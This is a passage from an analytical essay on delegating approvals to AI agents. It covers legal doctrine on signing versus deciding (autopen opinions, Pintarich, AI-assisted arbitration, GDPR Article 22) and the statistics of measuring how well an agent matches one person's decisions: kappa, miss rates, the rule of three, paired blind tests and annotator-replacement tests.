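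This last requirement matters for anyone who confirms an AI agent's answers in bulk. Say the company lets Ana do this, and after her flight she sees forty approvals listed by supplier and amount and clicks "confirm all". One invoice has a new bank account number, which isn't on the list. If she thinks the list contains everything important, her click doesn't ratify that payment. If she knows the list is incomplete and clicks anyway, she may have accepted the risk on the company's behalf. Either way, the legal result doesn't depend on what she would have answered if the invoice had come to her first. Her click is also weak evidence of what that answer would have been, since people sometimes endorse answers they never gave.

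All of this assumes that Ben is a person. The Restatement's comments treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so Ana's AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. If it goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw, Ana is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

Legislators have dealt with the most common case, contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as an automated means of starting or answering a transaction without an individual's review. Two such programs can make a contract even if no individual knew of their actions. A federal statute of 2000, the E-SIGN Act, also upholds contracts made through electronic agents if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, but it leaves other law to decide when that is so. The 1999 Act gives people a right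 to undo some mistakes they make in someone else's automated system, such as typing 100 instead of 10 when the system offers no chance to correct it, but it doesn't give Ana's company that right when its own agent makes the mistake.

So the drone company would probably get its money, at least if Ana's employer set up the software to issue approvals and let suppliers rely on them. Ana's own view of the price would hardly matter.

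### Signing and deciding

Some decisions belong to one person, who can't delegate them. One is the US President's decision to sign a bill. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, considers whether the President can sign by telling a subordinate to put the signature on the bill, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures. The practical problem resembles Ana's, because the President may be travelling when a bill has to take effect immediately, perhaps to prevent a government shutdown.

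The office concluded that the President can have someone else add the President's signature to a bill, but only after personally deciding to approve it. Its argument starts from what "sign" meant to lawyers when the Constitution was written. English and American courts had long accepted that people could sign a document by having someone else write their name. The office also found similar rulings inside the US government. In 1824 a Treasury Secretary was too ill to write, and the Attorney General, William Wirt, advised that he could use a stamp. Wirt saw no legal difference between a quill pen, a metal pen and a stamp. In 1918 a later Attorney General allowed a navy bureau chief's staff to affix the chief's signature to vouchers, as long as the chief had already passed judgment on them.

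In 1855, an Attorney General compared the President's decision to approve a bill to a senator's vote, which nobody else can cast. The office accepted this view but saw no conflict with the autopen, because a subordinate who affixes the President's signature as instructed isn't deciding whether to approve the bill.

On this reasoning, an agent that resends Ana's Tuesday approval after the payment system crashes is working as an autopen. An agent that predicts her view of the drone invoice is making the decision, which the President has to do in person. Batch approval can be either, depending on who chooses the items. A 1954 Justice Department memorandum suggested that the President could handle a group of officers' commissions by signing one document that listed the officers by name. Ana could likewise approve forty invoices by signing a list she had looked through. But if she signed an instruction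 to approve "the usual ones" and left the software to work out which those were, the software would be deciding which invoices to approve.

A signature looks the same whoever made the decision, so somebody has to keep a separate record of who did. Alfred Wheat, a government lawyer, made this point in 1926 about the President's printed signature on postmasters' commissions. He wanted the record to show that the President had chosen the person appointed, so a log that just said "approved" wouldn't have satisfied him.

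The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is legal advice, not a court ruling, and its rule against delegating the decision applies only where a particular person must make it. The Office notes that courts in ordinary agency cases rarely separated signing from deciding, because a principal could usually delegate both. For Ana, the distinction matters mainly for the €12,000 roof, which her company requires her to review herself.

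### A letter without a decision

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official with the power to decide sent a letter that looked like a decision without having made one.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to both men by phone. Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer system produced and sent a letter that he never read. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. This sum was described as including interest, though it was only slightly more than the tax alone. Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid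 on time.

The Taxation Office later said that the interest was still due. Celantano testified that he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the request about interest. He hadn't decided that request, partly because he wrongly thought he needed a senior officer's approval for an amount that large. In May 2016 the office cancelled a very small part of the interest and refused to cancel the rest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in the 2014 letter and couldn't use it again.

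Two of the three judges ruled for the Taxation Office. They agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter, but held that a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. There was a letter, but nobody had reached the conclusion in it. The judges accepted that this might seem unfair, and thought such cases would be rare.

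The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. Celantano was doing his job, had real and apparent authority, and deliberately caused a letter to go out. Kerr thought that if Celantano had dictated a letter, a typist had garbled it, and he had signed it unread, it would still have been a decision. In Kerr's view, an official shouldn't be able to disown what looks to everyone like a decision by pointing to what was in his head. Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare, since departments already made decisions in bulk by computer. One Australian statute, on the registration of business names, expressly treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

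Kerr's worry seems more justified now that agents write letters from scratch. But the majority's ruling is narrower than it first appears. Pintarich's lawyers hadn't argued at trial that the letter formed a contract, or that the office should be held to what it had led him to believe, and the court refused to let them add those arguments on appeal. The majority also said its two-part test was a general statement that might not suit every issue. Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal because the appeal had too little chance of success, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

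Under the majority's test, it wouldn't have helped Pintarich to prove that Celantano would have cancelled the interest if he had considered it. A perfect prediction by an AI agent wouldn't have helped either, because Celantano still wouldn't have reached a conclusion himself. So when a public official's agent answers from memory, the answer it sends may not be a decision, unless a statute provides otherwise.

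### Arbitrators who use AI

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties to a dispute agree to obey. The parties choose an arbitrator partly for who that person is, so it is awkward if the arbitrator lets ChatGPT do the work.

John LaPaglia made that accusation in a dispute with Valve, the company behind the online game shop Steam. He wanted about $3,267 in compensation because, he said, Valve had inflated prices by breaking competition law. The arbitrator heard his claim together with 22 others and rejected it in January 2025. In the *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* that LaPaglia (2025) filed in a federal court, his lawyer argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by "outsourcing" his role to AI. The lawyer also argued that the contract required a human arbitrator, because it promised a neutral arbitrator who would give a written decision with reasons.

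The evidence that the arbitrator had outsourced his decision to AI was thin. According to the petition, he issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas, and was about to leave for the Galápagos. He had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award contained claims that nobody had made at the hearing, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT's output was that it was probably AI-generated. None of this establishes who decided the case. An arbitrator can make a mistake about Roblox without using AI, and a chatbot's output is weak evidence of who wrote a paragraph. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently penalised LaPaglia's own counsel for citing cases that an AI had made up. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced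 His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that a quotation in the petition seems to come from an annotation, not from the 1853 case cited for it.

*Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) left the main question unanswered. The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. The petition raised no issue of federal law, and an award of zero dollars didn't meet the $75,000 minimum for a dispute between citizens of different states. Valve told the court that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award.

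The Superior Court of Québec considered the question four months later in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and an arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the provider missed a 90-day deadline. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the arbitrator's reasoning rested on court decisions and legal writings that didn't exist. The judge, Martin Sheehan, found that the arbitrator had in effect delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to check the result. Sheehan set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator.

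Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the provider had also attacked the 90-day deadline. Judge Sheehan rejected that argument, holding that an arbitrator's legal error is no ground for annulment and agreeing with the arbitrator that the deadline was valid, but still threw out the award. The blog Administrative Law Matters calls the problem a basic one of sub-delegation, since the parties had appointed the arbitrator and not ChatGPT.

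The invented cases prove that the arbitrator didn't check his reasons, but not that he didn't reach his own conclusion. He might have read the contract, concluded that the claim was late, and asked the AI only for supporting citations. But parties to an arbitration are owed reasons as well as a result, and Sheehan treated the arbitrator's personal reasoning as part of the job. He still allowed for help, comparing AI to the secretaries and law clerks who may assist arbitrators and judges as long as the decision-maker keeps responsibility for the text. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) notes that AI drafting, or even a wrong citation, doesn't automatically invalidate an award.

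### Automated decisions, code and peer review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

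Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click the final button. The European Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, even though the bank couldn't.

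Suppose Ana worked for that bank and refused every applicant whose score fell below a certain line. Her name would be in the log, but under the SCHUFA ruling the decision would have come when the software produced the score. It wouldn't matter that she might have refused the same applicants after reading their files.

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's documentation in 2025, its AI reviewer, Copilot, only leaves comments and never approves, so its reviews don't count towards the required number. This prevents an AI that reviews under its own name from supplying a required approval, but it does much less to stop an agent that clicks "approve" from a developer's account, because GitHub goes by the account and its permissions.

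Scientific conferences have had to be more specific, because they ask reviewers for pages of comments. The International Conference on Machine Learning used two policies for its 2026 meeting. The stricter one banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their own wording, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to outline or write the review. The International Conference on Learning Representations was less strict that year. It required reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for whatever they submitted.

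The first conference's permissive policy resembles the President's use of an autopen, because reviewers can get help with the writing once they have judged the paper. Using a model in place of that judgement would break the rule even if the model predicted the reviewer's opinion perfectly. The rule seems right if the conference wants the opinion of someone who has thought about the paper. The looser policy mainly ensures that someone can be blamed for the review.

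### Payment mandates

The problem is a practical one for payment companies, because an agent that buys the wrong thing has spent real money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign digital *mandates* that nobody can alter without detection. At launch, one kind recorded the user's on-the-spot decision to buy a specific basket of goods at a specific price. Another recorded standing instructions for a purchase that the agent would make later, when the user wasn't there.

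Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, explains that a signed mandate proves that a user authorised the spending, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It stays within budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also founded an AI company, thinks that no existing rule clearly settles who should bear the loss.

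ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, avoids most of this by having the user approve each purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, and thinks it should, since an agent that has to ask every time only makes checkout faster. Mandates would then have to record more than a spending limit. They could include the user's priorities and the cases in which the agent must ask first, such as anything nonrefundable. That would help with the flights, but it would help with the hotel only if the user had thought to mention the beach, and people delegate partly so that they don't have to think of everything.

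### Why the person's wishes seldom decide the case

Most of these rules depend on who had authority to answer and on what somebody knew or considered, which is sensible because these facts are easier to prove than what a person would have decided. An appointment usually leaves a document, and a court can ask an official what he read before a letter went out. But there is no record of what Ana would have said about an invoice she never saw, and once the money is gone, she has a motive to say she would have objected to the price.

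The law does consider a person's wishes to a limited extent. Ben's actual authority depends partly on what he could reasonably think he was meant to do, and a court could compare a purchase with a detailed mandate. But both cover only what the person managed to express, so a company could follow all of these rules and still have an agent that often answers differently from Ana.

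## What agreement between two approvals can show

To find out how often an agent answers differently from Ana, her company can have both of them decide whether to approve the same invoices and calculate the *agreement rate*, the share of invoices on which they give the same answer. This rate is easy to misread when one of them approves nearly everything, as Ana does.

### Two agents and a thousand invoices

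Suppose the company tests two agents on a year of Ana's invoices. One of them approves every invoice it gets.

| | Rubber stamp approves | Rubber stamp rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves | 970 | 0 | 970 |
| Ana rejects | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The rubber stamp agrees with Ana on 97 percent of the invoices but approves all 30 that she rejects. The other agent rejects 24 of those 30 but also rejects 40 invoices that Ana approves.

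| | Careful agent approves | Careful agent rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves | 930 | 40 | 970 |
| Ana rejects | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

They agree on 930 + 24 = 954 invoices, or 95.4 percent. A manager who relied on the agreement rate would choose the rubber stamp.

The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes, describes a panel that judged whether a group of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60 and 82.5 percent of the cases. But if two members each call 80 percent of operations appropriate and their answers are unrelated, they will still agree on 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Readers who don't know how often each member said "appropriate" can't tell whether the panel agreed more than it would have by chance.

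Ana's colleagues usually see only the agent's approval, and want to know how likely it is that she would have approved too. If the agent is the rubber stamp, the chance is 97 percent, which they could have guessed without the agent. If it is the careful agent, the chance is 930 out of 936, or 99.4 percent, so the chance that Ana would have rejected the invoice drops from 3 percent to about 0.6 percent. The careful agent's rejections are a much worse guide to her view, since she agrees with only 24 of the 64. The company should probably send those 64 invoices to Ana instead of straight back to the suppliers. She would still not have to review the other 936.

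### Correcting for chance

The usual remedy is *kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It compares the observed agreement, *p*, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two unrelated reviewers would reach by chance if each kept their own approval rate:

κ = (*p* − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance predicts. It can also be negative.

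For the rubber stamp, chance alone predicts that both approve 0.97 × 1 of the time and both reject 0.03 × 0 of the time. So *p*ₑ is 0.97, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is 0. For the careful agent, which approves 93.6 percent of invoices:

*p*ₑ = 0.97 × 0.936 + 0.03 × 0.064 ≈ 0.910

κ = (0.954 − 0.910) / (1 − 0.910) ≈ 0.49

Kappa therefore ranks the two agents sensibly. A kappa of 0.49 counts as "moderate" agreement under a common rule of thumb. The standard error formula in the University of York notes gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.63, so even with a thousand invoices, the agreement could be "fair", "moderate" or "good".

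A well-known objection to kappa is that it changes with the approval rate even when the reviewers' error rates stay the same. Suppose the careful agent moves to a department where the reviewer rejects half of all invoices, and it still misses 20 percent of the rejections and wrongly rejects about 4 percent of the rest. Its kappa rises to 0.76, although its agreement rate falls to 88 percent. If the reviewer rejected only 5 invoices in 1,000, kappa would be 0.15. The York notes prove this more generally for two observers who are equally accurate on both kinds of case. Unless the observers are always right or purely guessing, kappa is highest when the two kinds are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one becomes rare.

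Kappa is defensible here because when rejections are very rare, a few wrong ones outnumber the right ones and make the agent less useful. But a difference in kappa between Ana's agent and one in another department may reflect differences between the departments' invoices rather than between the agents.

Kappa also doesn't show which mistakes an agent makes. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*, a journal article, cites work from 1990 on the odd results that kappa gives in two-by-two tables, and one is easy to construct for Ana. A lenient agent that caught only 15 of her 30 rejections but wrongly rejected just 14 invoices would have the same kappa as the careful agent, to two decimal places.

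| Agent | Agreement rate | Kappa | Ana's rejections missed | Ana's approvals wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 97.0% | 0 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 970 (0%) |
| Careful | 95.4% | 0.49 | 6 of 30 (20%) | 40 of 970 (4.1%) |
| Lenient | 97.1% | 0.49 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 14 of 970 (1.4%) |

Which agent is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed rejection costs the company €400 on average. If a wrong rejection costs €10 of somebody's time, the careful agent's mistakes cost €2,800 a year and the lenient agent's cost €6,140. If a wrong rejection holds up a supplier and costs €300, the careful agent's mistakes cost €14,400 a year, more than the lenient agent's €10,200 or the rubber stamp's €12,000. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa contains enough information to calculate these costs, so it is better to report the last two columns separately. They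 show the *miss rate*, which is the share of Ana's rejections that the agent approves, and the share of her approvals that it rejects. Companies that run an automated check alongside human reviewers can fill in the same table from their own records.

### How many rejections a test needs

The careful agent's miss rate of 20 percent is a rough estimate, because it comes from only 30 rejections and the 970 approvals provide no information about it. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 39 percent.

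Even an agent that misses none of Ana's rejections may have been lucky. Let *m* be its true miss rate, and suppose she has rejected *n* invoices in the test. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance that the agent catches every one is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *m* at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

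When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record on a year's 30 rejections gives an upper bound on *m* of about 10 percent.

The bound falls below 5 percent when *n* is at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the company needs 59 rejections. Ana rejects 3 invoices in every 100, so she has to review about 2,000 ordinary invoices, or two years' worth. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 rejections and about 3,100 invoices. A bound below 1 percent requires 299 rejections even with no misses, which would take Ana ten years. The vendor will have replaced the model long before then, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

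These figures also depend on the rejections being a fair sample of future ones. If 20 of the 59 were invoices from the same courier with the same fault, they would be closer to one test than to 20.

The company can speed this up by giving Ana more of the invoices she is likely to reject. Suppose a simple filter flags new suppliers, missing order numbers and unusual prices. It flags 100 of a year's 1,000 invoices, including 24 of the 30 she rejects. Almost one flagged invoice in four is then a rejection, so Ana reaches 59 rejections after about 250 flagged invoices instead of 2,000 ordinary ones.

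A clean record on flagged invoices only covers the rejections that the filter can find. A fifth of Ana's rejections are among the 900 invoices the filter doesn't flag, and the agent might miss all of those. The agent's overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 percent. The company should also give Ana a random sample of unflagged invoices. If she sees one in three of them, each rejection she makes there should count three times in the overall miss rate. This part of the test stays slow because nobody can predict which unflagged invoices she will reject.

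The company should choose which invoices Ana checks without using the agent's answers. If she checks only the invoices the agent rejected, she will find its wrong rejections but none of its misses. The company also shouldn't compare kappa on the flagged invoices with kappa on ordinary ones. Even if the careful agent's rates of misses and wrong rejections stayed the same, its kappa would be 0.78 on the flagged invoices, compared with 0.49 on ordinary ones.

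### Answers that are not independent

Testing the agent on the rejections already in Ana's file would be quicker still, but the agent has the file too. If the company gives it the printers' invoice from 3 March, it can find that day's record and reply "rejected", which only shows that the search works.

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses this kind of check in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man who isn't sure when a train leaves tries to check by remembering how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page can't confirm anything unless it can itself be tested, and compares the man to someone who buys "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that what he had read was true. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent". The remark is part of an argument that nobody could have a language that only its user could in principle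 understand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* summarises it, but the point about newspapers applies well beyond that argument.

A second copy of the paper confirms only that the first wasn't misprinted. Likewise, an agent that correctly returns Ana's March answer has passed a test of its record-keeping. Good record-keeping is most of what the agent needs to repeat her decisions, but passing this test is very little evidence about drone hire.

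The company can still test the agent against old answers if it hides them from the agent first. It could delete the last two months of records from a copy of the memory and test the agent on the invoices from those months. It would also have to delete anything the system had derived from those records. If the note "Ana requires a delivery note from the printers" came partly from the March rejection, deleting only the March record would leave the answer in the note.

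A different problem arises if Ana sees the agent's answer before she gives her own. How strongly people lean towards an answer on the screen is an empirical question, but even a moderate pull distorts the figures a lot. Suppose Ana goes along with the careful agent half the time when she would otherwise have disagreed. She now approves 3 of the 6 invoices it wrongly approved and rejects 20 of the 40 it wrongly rejected. Agreement rises from 95.4 to 97.7 percent and kappa from 0.49 to 0.78. The log now contains 47 rejections by Ana, of which the agent missed 3, so its miss rate seems to have dropped from 20 percent to about 6, although the agent hasn't changed. If she always clicked "confirm", agreement would be 100 percent for any agent.

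To test whether an agent will match Ana's next decision, it's fine for the agent to have studied 1,000 of her past ones, as long as their answers to the new invoice don't influence each other. But if the question is whether the invoice is in order, learning from Ana is a weakness, because the agent can learn to miss the same problems she does.

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 invoices are bad, that Ana rejects 30 of them and approves the other 10, and that nobody rejects a good invoice. The chance that an invoice Ana approved is bad is then 10 in 970, or about 1 percent. If a second reviewer also misses a quarter of bad invoices, but independently of Ana, an invoice they both approve has about a 0.26 percent chance of being bad. An agent that has learned from Ana not to compare account numbers might instead miss exactly the 10 that she misses. Its approval would then leave the chance at about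 1 percent, however often the company runs it.

The agent that copies Ana's habits agrees with her on all 1,000 invoices, while the independent reviewer disagrees with her on about 15. Those disagreements make the second opinion useful, so a company can't use the same agent as both a faithful stand-in for Ana and a good check on her. If it wants two approvals on the €12,000 roof because two people are less likely to be fooled than one, approval from an agent with her habits doesn't add that protection.

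### From agreement to tracking

Agreement doesn't show that an agent is tracking Ana in Pettit's sense, which requires that its answer would change if hers did. Robert Nozick, one of Sen's critics over liberty, had made a similar condition central to his theory of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, a person knows something if:

1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it weren't true, she wouldn't believe it;
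4. if things were slightly different and it were still true, she would still believe it.

Nozick says that such a belief *tracks* the truth. His conditions are easy to adapt to a delegate by replacing the truth with Ana's own answer. When both would approve an invoice, the agent's approval tracks hers if:

1. Ana would approve the invoice;
2. the agent approves it;
3. if Ana wouldn't approve it, the agent wouldn't either;
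4. if the invoice were slightly different and Ana would still approve it, so would the agent.

The agreement rate measures only the first two conditions and the matching pair for rejections. The rubber stamp meets conditions 1, 2 and 4 but fails condition 3 on each of the 970 invoices that Ana approves. An agent that rejected invoices for trivial reasons, such as an unusual font, would fail condition 4.

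Applying condition 3 means working out what would have to be different for Ana to say no. Nozick's conditions concern situations close to the actual one, which for invoices are the ordinary ways a bill goes wrong, such as a missing delivery note or a price above the one agreed. Ana would also reject the electricity bill if it came from a company that doesn't exist, but an agent shouldn't get much credit for spotting that. Her answer can also change while the invoice stays the same, as it did when she heard about the caterer's missing food, and an agent that works from memory can't adjust its answer until somebody tells it.

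An agent that can abstain can also meet condition 3 if it would have referred a doubtful invoice to Ana instead of approving it. But an agent that refers every invoice to Ana always meets condition 3 and is no use to her, so a fair test has to count abstentions separately.

Tracking also requires more than a low miss rate on past invoices. Suppose Ana rejects print invoices that have no delivery note, and all of those last year were for more than €1,000, while all the ones with a note were for less. An agent that rejected print invoices over €1,000 would have matched her perfectly all year, but it would then approve an €800 invoice for leaflets that never arrived. Counting matches can't distinguish between two reasons that always occur together in the records, so someone has to deliberately test cases where only one of them applies.

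### A blind test with paired invoices

The conditions suggest a test that the company could run in a few weeks.

1. Freeze a copy of the agent, including its memory, its settings and the version of the model.
2. Collect invoices that neither Ana nor the agent has seen.
3. Make a second version of each invoice that differs in one respect. In half of the pairs, change something Ana seems to care about, such as removing the delivery note. In the other half, change something she doesn't seem to care about, such as the layout.
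4. Shuffle all the invoices and have both of them answer. Neither sees the other's answers, and Ana's don't go into the agent's memory until the test is over.
5. Sort the pairs by what Ana did. Where she approved one version and rejected the other, count how often the agent did the same. Where she gave both versions the same answer, count how often the agent did too.

Hiding earlier answers is ordinary practice in other fields. In a pilot test, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sent economists to observe 540 jobs it had already collected data on and told them not to look at the earlier data. Where possible, two economists watched the same employee for an hour.

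In step 5, Ana's answers determine which differences matter, not the tester's guesses. If she approves the print invoice even without its delivery note, the pair tests whether the agent's answer also stays the same. She should see the two versions some days apart, because if she sees them side by side she will spot the difference and may start to treat it as important. Her own answers wouldn't always match if she saw the same invoice twice, so nobody should expect the agent to get every pair right. Because the model's replies are partly random, the company should run each invoice through the agent several times.

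The rubber stamp would follow none of Ana's changes and stay constant in all the other pairs. An agent that tossed a coin would follow a quarter of her changes and stay constant in half of the others. These two figures show that neither agent is tracking Ana, even if her approval rate is 97 percent.

The pairs also show where an agent goes wrong. Suppose Ana's answer changes in 60 pairs and the agent's answer changes with hers in 48. Those 48 might include all 20 pairs with a missing delivery note and all 20 with a missing order number, but only 8 of the 20 in which the price was 10% too high. The company can then let the agent answer when the price matches the order and send the rest to Ana.

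Since the tester makes the second versions, the company doesn't have to wait for bad invoices. If the agent follows Ana in all 59 changed pairs, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of 5 percent on its failure rate, using 118 invoices instead of 2,000. But the bound applies only to invoices like those in the test. The tester can vary only what somebody has thought of, and real invoices will have other problems. Missing delivery notes may also make up a third of the test but only a twentieth of Ana's real rejections. It therefore makes sense to use the pairs to find an agent's weaknesses early and a random sample of real invoices to estimate its miss rate.

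One pair worth including is the cleaning company's invoice with its real bank account and the same invoice with the fraudster's account. Ana approves both, so an agent that rejects the fake loses a point in this test, even though rejecting it would have prevented the fraud.

### Beating other reviewers and matching one person

Researchers face a related problem when they decide whether a language model can replace the people they pay to label data, for instance to mark which restaurant reviews are positive. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators and usually between 50 and 100 items.

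Suppose Ana and her colleagues Ben and Carla all review the same 100 invoices, and so does the agent. The test then goes as follows:

1. Leave out one person, say Ben. On each invoice, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same answer as the agent, and what share gave the same answer as Ben.
2. Give the agent a point if its share is at least as high as Ben's, and give Ben a point if his is at least as high as the agent's. In a tie, both get one.
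3. Work out the proportion of invoices on which each of them got a point. Call these ρ(agent) and ρ(Ben).
4. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether ρ(agent) is significantly greater than ρ(Ben) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the agent is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd-workers.
5. Repeat this with Ana left out and then with Carla left out, and correct for having run several tests.
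6. If the agent wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

The allowance lets an agent "win" against Ben while doing slightly worse than him. But it also gives the researchers a yes or a no, whereas an agreement rate or a kappa would leave them wondering how high is high enough.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one wording of the prompt. The results depended heavily on the task. For example, all the models they tried on photographs of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

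The agent can pass this test without answering as Ana would. Suppose all three people reject 5 of the 100 invoices because the sums are wrong. Ana also rejects 10 that have no delivery note, which Ben and Carla don't care about. The agent rejects only the 5 with wrong sums. When the company leaves Ben out, he and the agent tie on every invoice because they gave identical answers, and the allowance turns the tie into a win for the agent. The same happens with Carla. When the company leaves Ana out, the agent beats her because it agrees with Ben and Carla on every invoice, while she disagrees with them on 10. The agent therefore beats all three people, even though it missed 10 of Ana's 15 rejections.

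This holds beyond the example. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the score is the share of people who gave the same answer, an agent that always gives the majority's answer does as well as possible, with ρ equal to 1 against everyone. The closer an agent comes to always giving the majority's answer, the less it can reflect anything peculiar to Ana.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test designed for cases where different people have labelled different items. For each item, the procedure draws three human answers at random, replaces one with the model's, and measures how well the panel agrees before and after the swap. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the evidence shows that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10 percent. About 100 items are often enough, and the procedure never uses the annotators'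 identities. That is convenient for someone labelling restaurant reviews, but checking whether an agent answers as Ana would requires knowing which answers are hers.

Omar and colleagues also simulated a pool of people split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. The results were similar with real ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups when the researchers tested each group separately. A test that can hide a group's views can also hide those of one person, such as Ana.

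The original test can also let a rubber stamp pass. In one dataset, people rated how consistent summaries were with the articles they summarised, and the majority's score was 5 out of 5 for 89 percent of the summaries. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the humans on nearly every item. They propose weighting each item by how rare its answer is. For Ana, each rejection would count about 33 times (1,000/30) and each approval about 1.03 times (1,000/970), so that rejections and approvals carry equal weight overall. The rubber stamp's weighted agreement with her would be 50 percent, and the careful agent's would be 88 percent. But the weighting adds no new information, and by their formula for effective sample size, Ana's 1,000 invoices would count as only about 116.

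Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of the test for a single expert, which is much closer to Ana's case. It uses her answers as the standard and checks whether the agent matches them more often than other people do. This would suit a company that has to choose between Ben and the agent while Ana is on leave. But it still compares the agent with Ben. If Ben catches 30 percent of the invoices that Ana would reject and the agent catches half, the agent can beat him comfortably and still approve the other half. They warn that researchers could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators. So the company still needs to know the agent's miss rate against Ana's answers.

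The evidence is more favourable when the aim is to get the answer right. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on their one dataset with known correct labels, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. Of the 9 combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A company that only wants its invoices handled as a competent team would handle them could reasonably use a test like this, and it needn't worry that the agent doesn't share Ana's grudge against the courier. But the test can't detect mistakes that the agent shares with the whole team, such as failing to compare account numbers when nobody in the office does.

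## Studies that compare a delegate's prediction with the person's own answer

A company can count how often its agent misses one of Ana's rejections, but that doesn't show how well any delegate could have done. Researchers have tested husbands and wives who answer for each other, software that predicts which data people will share, and language models that fill in questionnaires as particular individuals. Usually the person and the delegate answer the same questions separately, and the researchers count how often their answers match. As with the rubber stamp, a high count means little if a delegate that knows nothing about the person could score as high.

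### Relatives who answer for patients

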